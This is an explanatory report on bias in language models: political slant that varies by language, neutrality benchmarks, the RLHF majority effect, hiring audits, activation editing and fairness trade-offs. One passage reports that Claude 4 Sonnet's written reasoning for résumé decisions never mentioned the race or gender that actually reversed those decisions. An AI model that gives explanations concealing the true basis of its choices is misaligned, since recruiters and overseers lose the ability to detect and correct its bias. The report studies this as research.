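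Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 other countries. For countries with tighter media control, models gave more favourable answers in the country's own language than in English. This finding is narrower than the United Nations panel's summary, which says that models rate such countries more favourably. This part of the study is a correlation, and no outsider knows exactly what commercial models trained on. The training experiment makes state media a plausible cause, at least for China.

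Chatbots now also search the web, so cleaning their training data wouldn't be enough to remove bias. According to *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), when questions were in a country's language, 16.7% of AI systems' citations of that country's outlets were to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when the questions were in English.

Democracies also influence the political views that models express. In *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, Walker and Timoneda (2024) had two OpenAI models complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times in each of three languages. Coders counted the completions that supported abortion.

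| Model | Polish | Swedish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 67% | 96% |

The GPT-3.5 figures follow public opinion, with Poland the most conservative of the three societies, Sweden the most liberal and the United States in between. GPT-3.5 also completed a sentence about Catalan independence negatively 61% of the time in Spanish and 31% of the time in Catalan. Walker and Timoneda convincingly attribute the differences between languages to the training data. They attribute the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to OpenAI's filters, but this is less certain because the two models also differed in size and training data. The count also put bland completions, such as one about how often the woman visits a doctor, in the same category as "guilty of murder", so part of the rise to 96% could come from GPT-4 giving fewer irrelevant answers.

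In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, rather than asking for the models' opinions directly. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how positive the writer seemed to be about the person. Western models described figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights relatively positively, while Russian models did so for figures associated with Russia and nationalisation. Most of the people whom American models rated far higher in English than Chinese models did in Chinese were Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

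This method is closer to ordinary use than a political quiz, but it doesn't show that the makers' views caused the differences. A Chinese company's model may have been trained on more Chinese text, which alone could explain much of the result. The scores are also relative, so Buyl and colleagues could show that two models differ, but not that either was biased. They had no neutral point to measure from and deliberately didn't look for one.

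### Whether a slanted model changes minds

The 2025 report cites some evidence that biased models influence users. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Jillian Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without saying which. Participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics before and after a short chat. In a second task, they acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. On both tasks, participants tended to shift towards the chatbot's political leaning, including those from the opposing party.

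The experiment shows that a slanted chatbot can move opinions, though it probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary one. The researchers had instructed the slanted chatbots to be strongly partisan, few participants had firm views on the obscure topics, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The larger effects in the United Nations panel's report have a similar limitation. One model shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points in a laboratory, but its developers had optimised it to persuade. A mild slant that reaches hundreds of millions of people could still matter, but no experiment has yet measured its effect.

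### What would count as a neutral answer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which treats some debiasing as the source of bias. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain documentation from vendors and give users a way to report violations, but it set no score that a model must reach.

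The order's supporters have a good argument that a developer who retrains a model to be more progressive imposes its views on people who never agreed to them, and that a government that serves all citizens shouldn't pay for that. If OpenAI's filters caused the jump to 96% in English, it is the kind of change these supporters worry about. So is the preference for women and Black candidates that hiring audits found in later models. But the argument is weak where it assumes that a model would be neutral if developers left it alone. Before any such retraining, a model has already absorbed Polish views in Polish and the Chinese government's views in Chinese. The order is also lopsided because it names only a left-wing ideology, when developers can push models to the right too.

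Other researchers hold that no neutral point exists. Buyl and colleagues draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wanted democracies to let opposing views compete openly instead of being suppressed. On this view, even a careful summary favours a side when it uses "foetus" or "unborn child", or treats a question as open or settled. A range of models with visible differences would therefore be healthier than a single model presented as neutral. Some answers are still less slanted than others, however, and a 2025 paper by Fisher and colleagues argues that developers can approximate political neutrality even though they can't fully achieve it.

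Developers have tried to measure how close models come to political neutrality. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Neutrality here means staying objective however loaded the question is. A model loses points if it states political opinions as its own, covers only one side, escalates the user's language, dismisses the user's view or refuses without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. The second figure is weak evidence of neutrality, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

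Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, defines neutrality as putting equal effort into opposing requests. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Grok 4 at 96%, and ahead of GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader, although two competitors' models scored higher, which is somewhat reassuring. Anthropic has since included the test in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

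Treating opposing views symmetrically works well for disputes about values but badly for disputes about facts. A model that argued equally hard for and against the safety of vaccines would look even-handed but mislead its users. The executive order has the same problem, because it requires both truth and neutrality but doesn't specify what to do when one party is wrong about the facts. Both companies also concentrated on American politics in English, so a model could do very well on either test and still give Chinese speakers a more flattering picture of their government.

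In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood and colleagues, about 10,000 Americans judged the political slant of models' answers. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a lean to the left on many questions, and answers from models told to be neutral seemed less slanted. Judging neutrality by public opinion makes the standard harder for a company to tailor to itself, but the result then depends on who is asked, so an answer that seems balanced to Americans might seem far to the left in Poland.

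Developers could help settle the factual part of the dispute by releasing each model from before and after the training that shapes its answers, and letting people from several parties and countries rate both versions without knowing which was which. If the slant appeared only in the later version, the order's supporters would be right about its source. If the earlier version already had it, leaving the model alone would preserve it. Tests of even-handedness in many languages would show whether a good score in English carries over. People would still have to decide whether a Pole and a Swede who ask the same question about abortion should get the same answer.

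## Whether bias can be removed, and at what cost

The 2025 report warns that methods for making a model treat people as its developer intends can create new biases.

### Three places to intervene

Developers can try to remove bias by changing the data, the training or the outputs. The firm in the earlier example, which trains a hiring model on graded interviews, could pay a more varied group of graders to mark the interviews again. Relabelling can make data more consistent, but it is slow and expensive, and it would not change the firm's past hiring decisions.

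The firm could instead change the training by having people rate the model's answers and rewarding the fair ones, but the model would also learn those people's other preferences. Or the firm could leave the model unchanged and set a separate cutoff score for each group, so that equal shares of each get interviews. It would then need to know every applicant's group, and since 1991 US law has banned employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

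Many companies combine these methods, but a fix for one bias can make another worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) measured this with a score out of 100 that combines how well a model handles language with how far it avoids stereotypes. Techniques aimed at racial bias lowered the average score on race by 1.70 points and the score on professions by 3.20. Techniques aimed at bias about professions lowered the score on professions by 3.16. The paper calls that last drop "catastrophic", which is too strong for three points out of 100 with only modest statistical support, but it is still a bad sign that these techniques lowered the score they were meant to raise.

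### How human feedback can erase a minority view

RLHF can add bias if the people giving feedback are too alike, as the 2025 report notes. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, found a problem that more varied raters would not solve. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, which learns to score answers from raters' choices between pairs. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. In theory, the chatbot ends up giving each answer with a probability proportional to

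starting probability × e^(score ÷ penalty weight).

Suppose raters split 60 to 40 between two answers. An accurate reward model represents this as odds of 1.5 to 1. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the penalty weight is 1, the trained model keeps the 60–40 split. With a weight of 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, so the majority answer appears about 98% of the time even though the reward model is accurate.

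The starting model's leaning also persists after training. With a weight of 1 and the same raters, a model that began by giving the majority answer 90% of the time ends at 93%. One that began at 10% ends at 14%, so most of its answers are still ones that most raters disliked.

These figures assume that training runs to its theoretical end point. Developers can stop early, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Xiao and colleagues point out that real reward models are imperfect, and that the penalty weight may then partly correct the scores.

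Their own remedy replaces the penalty with a term that rewards variety. The first version sometimes made Llama 2 repeat the word "thank" over and over, so they limited the new term to answers that were already plausible under the starting model. By their measure, the revised version brought the trained models 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences.

Whether a model should match the split among raters depends on the question. If raters split 60–40 between coffee and tea, a model can reasonably suggest each in that proportion. On a contested political question, matching the split would give each user one side at random, and a single answer that explained both sides would probably serve them better. RLHF can also hide a bias without removing it, as Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect bias.

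### When instructions stop working

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate, which worked well in the hypothetical decisions Tamkin and colleagues tested. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still works when the request looks more like real hiring. They took 111 IT résumés, varied the names and pronouns, and added one of four instructions against bias. When the request left out realistic hiring details, four open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, chose Black and White candidates for interviews at rates within about two percentage points of each other.

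The researchers then added the employer's name, its locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. In Mistral Small 24B the gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps reached 15 points with some combinations of model, context and instruction, and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Cutting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so they can't be the main cause.

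A recruiter could not have detected the bias by reading the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams and described the candidate's skills from government work as transferable. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, with the explanation that, among other things, a military and government background might not suit a technology company. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender had reversed Claude's decision, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

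Their prompts lacked a detailed job description, which a real employer would normally supply. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) retested the same résumés with a job description for a software engineer and again found bias. Five of their seven models favoured women, and five favoured Black-sounding names. The gaps were smaller, at 3 to 5 points, probably in part because the models reasoned before answering.

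Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found instructions even less effective in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma's racial bias in hiring more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and firmer wording made it reject every applicant. A model that rejects everyone shows no gap between groups, so a bias score means little without the acceptance rate.

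### Editing what the model computes

Both pairs of researchers then tried to remove race from the model's internal calculations. As a model reads text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks edited these in four steps:

1. They ran the model on Tamkin and colleagues' invented decisions and averaged the activations separately for people described as Black and as White.
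2. They subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result. This gave a direction in the model's activations that tracks race.
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation to that midpoint, in every layer, and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

They did the same for gender. An activation v becomes v − (v·u − b)u, where u is the direction and b is the midpoint. If White names averaged 3 along the race direction and Black names averaged −1, every applicant would now have a value of 1 along it.

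The editing cut the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked where deleting names from résumés would not have, when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college.

Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by 0.10 points for Mistral Small, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. A larger side effect, which got less attention, was that Gemma-3 12B accepted 67.0% of candidates in the realistic setting, up from 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But raising the acceptance rate of one of two equal-sized groups by 15 points, the largest gap they report, would raise the overall rate by only 7.5 points. Much of the 13.5-point increase therefore probably has another cause, and an employer would notice that its screening had become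 much less selective.

Nguyen and Tan used a more elaborate method that generalised poorly. They searched Gemma's activations for a "race subspace", a set of 500 dimensions out of 2,048. Swapping the values in this subspace between two applicants changed the model's decision much as swapping their names would. Giving every applicant the average value in the subspace reduced bias by 58% in university admissions and 38% in hiring. In admissions, though, it also reversed the order of the groups, as Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 62% to 57.5% for White applicants and rose from 50% to 63% for Black applicants.

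The subspace from admissions also worked for hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, the edited model rejected almost every applicant. When the profile explicitly stated the applicant's race, the edit did no better than a crude edit that averaged the whole layer.

It isn't clear why one edit generalized and the other did not. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and a single direction for race, and they edited every layer instead of one, but nobody has tested which of these differences mattered. Arcuschin and colleagues retested the bias but not the editing, so most of the evidence for editing still comes from the original experiments. Only someone with access to a model's internals can edit it this way, so an employer that rents a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic cannot.

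### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even with perfect control over a model, a developer would have to choose what to equalise. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as White people. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true at once, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related result.

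The conflict comes from base rates, the share of each group that has the property the test predicts. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. In each group, the test finds 80% of the true cases, and 80% of its positive calls are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases found | 400 | 160 |
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
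| People who are not cases | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be falsely accused as one in group B, although the test is equally thorough and equally reliable for both groups. Equalizing these rates means giving up equal thoroughness or equal reliability. If the test also wrongly flagged 20% of innocent people in group B, half of its positive results in that group would be wrong. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping positive results equally reliable would mean finding only 100 of that group's 500 true cases. No algorithm can avoid this trade-off unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

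The 2025 report cites two replies. In the first, Andrew Bell and colleagues argued in 2023 that people rarely need exact equality, and that if a small difference between groups is acceptable, many models can come close on several fairness criteria at once. The example above supports this. With base rates of 50% and 45%, the false-flag rates would be 20% and about 16%. With the original base rates but a test that was 95% thorough and 95% reliable, they would be 5% and 1.25%. The theorem still rules out meeting every criterion exactly, but the size of the gap depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are and how good the test is.

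In 2021, Kit Rodolfa and colleagues tested the assumption that reducing bias makes predictions less accurate. They studied real public policy problems, such as deciding which people should get scarce mental health support. They adjusted the cutoffs for each group so that the help reached similar shares of those who needed it, and accuracy barely fell. This is good evidence that one kind of fairness can be achieved with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because they equalised only one fairness criterion. A US employer could not legally copy the method by setting cutoffs by race.

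### How far this applies to chatbots

The theorem concerns a test with a yes-or-no output, a known population and a right answer that eventually becomes known. These conditions hold when an employer uses a chatbot to accept or reject applicants, but not when a chatbot writes a poem or explains a law, because those tasks have no base rate.

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Jacy Anthis and colleagues argue that the usual definitions of fairness either make no sense for a general-purpose model or become unmanageable. The model serves too many groups in too many situations, and a developer can't remove race or gender from ordinary text the way one deletes a column from a spreadsheet. The college test illustrates that last point. Despite its title, the paper doesn't offer a mathematical proof, and it leaves room for making a model fair in a particular use. It recommends judging models in context,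 with developers taking responsibility and affected people participating.

Karvonen and Marks's findings support this view. If a paragraph about company culture can bring back a bias that seemed to be gone, a developer can't certify a model as fair once and for all. But an employer can test its own prompt with its own adverts before using it.

### Telling a stereotype from a fact

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of 19th-century US senators as women of colour and of German soldiers in the Second World War as people of various ethnicities. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Requests such as "a doctor" did need some correction, because image generators had tended to draw pilots as men and to overrepresent White people in most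 occupations.

Google's mistake was to apply the correction regardless of context. Drawing every nineteenth-century senator as White would also have been wrong, because Hiram Revels, who was Black, entered the Senate in 1870. But no woman served there until 1922. Accurate images require historical knowledge that no general setting for diversity can supply.

Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test of this ability, which they call difference awareness. In some of its 16,000 questions, groups should get different answers, and in others they shouldn't. For example, compulsory military service in the United States applies to men but not women, so a model that treated both alike would misstate the law. One score measures how often a model recognises a difference that matters, and another measures whether it avoids differentiating between groups when it shouldn't. Existing debiasing methods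 could make models worse at recognising real differences.

That finding is a problem for activation editing. Making a model ignore race and gender is appropriate for screening résumés, but it could be dangerous in a medical assistant, since sickle cell disease is more common among people of African descent. A developer could turn the edit on for hiring and off for medicine, but a general chatbot often has to determine which kind of question it is answering.

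Better knowledge would settle only some of these cases. Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact from questions of value, such as whether an insult does more harm when aimed at one group than at another. A model can look up who has to register for the draft, but people disagree about the right answers to the value questions, and the 2025 report is right to treat this as an open problem.

### How to know when bias is low enough

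The other open problem in the 2025 report is measuring success, which is hard partly because each test catches only some kinds of bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from hiring experiments that researchers need several tests, including questions a model rarely encounters. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose possible biases instead of starting from a fixed list. They found that two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, which a test of race and gender would have missed.

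Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, compared three small models' internal estimates of a user's expertise with the complexity of the models' answers. The estimates varied more between groups than the answers did. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that models can have hidden biases about race and gender, but the caption to their main results reports no significant differences for either. The evidence is stronger for income, which also affected the answers. A hidden association does no harm unless it affects what the model does, which may happen in a new context. When they artificially lowered the internal estimate in a hiring task, the share of candidates that Llama-3-8B accepted fell from 95% to 41%.

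Someone also has to decide how much bias reduction is enough. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate suggests discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the hiring test by Nguyen and Tan, the unedited Gemma accepted 62% of Black applicants and 69.5% of White ones, a ratio of 89%, so it met that threshold without any correction.

For small groups, even a clear threshold may not help. If an employer receives 200 applications from members of a religious minority and accepts about half, chance alone can move that rate by 7 points either way. A real gap of 3 points could not be distinguished from chance. Researchers can invent thousands of applicants to make the sample large enough, but the result then depends on how realistic those applicants are.

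### What would show whether the trade-offs are severe

Most of the evidence on the drawbacks of removing bias comes from small or older models, and most studies measure only one or two drawbacks. GPT-5.4-mini was the only model without a race or gender gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that a developer can remove a measured bias and still sell a capable product. But that audit used bare profiles, a kind of test that Karvonen and Marks found too easy, and outsiders can't see what OpenAI gave up to achieve the result.

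A developer could settle much of this by applying each remedy to one current model at several strengths. At each strength, the developer would record the gaps between groups in a range of realistic settings, the acceptance rate, general ability and difference awareness, including for groups the remedy did not target. For hiring, it would also need employers' records of how well people later did the job.

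If the gaps closed while predictions of job performance and the other scores barely changed, the trade-off would be mild, as Rodolfa and colleagues found in public policy. The trade-off would be severe if closing the gap by one point lowered accuracy by a point or more, or if correcting racial bias consistently worsened bias by age or disability. The answer may well differ between hiring and medicine, so the developer would have to run the test separately for each.
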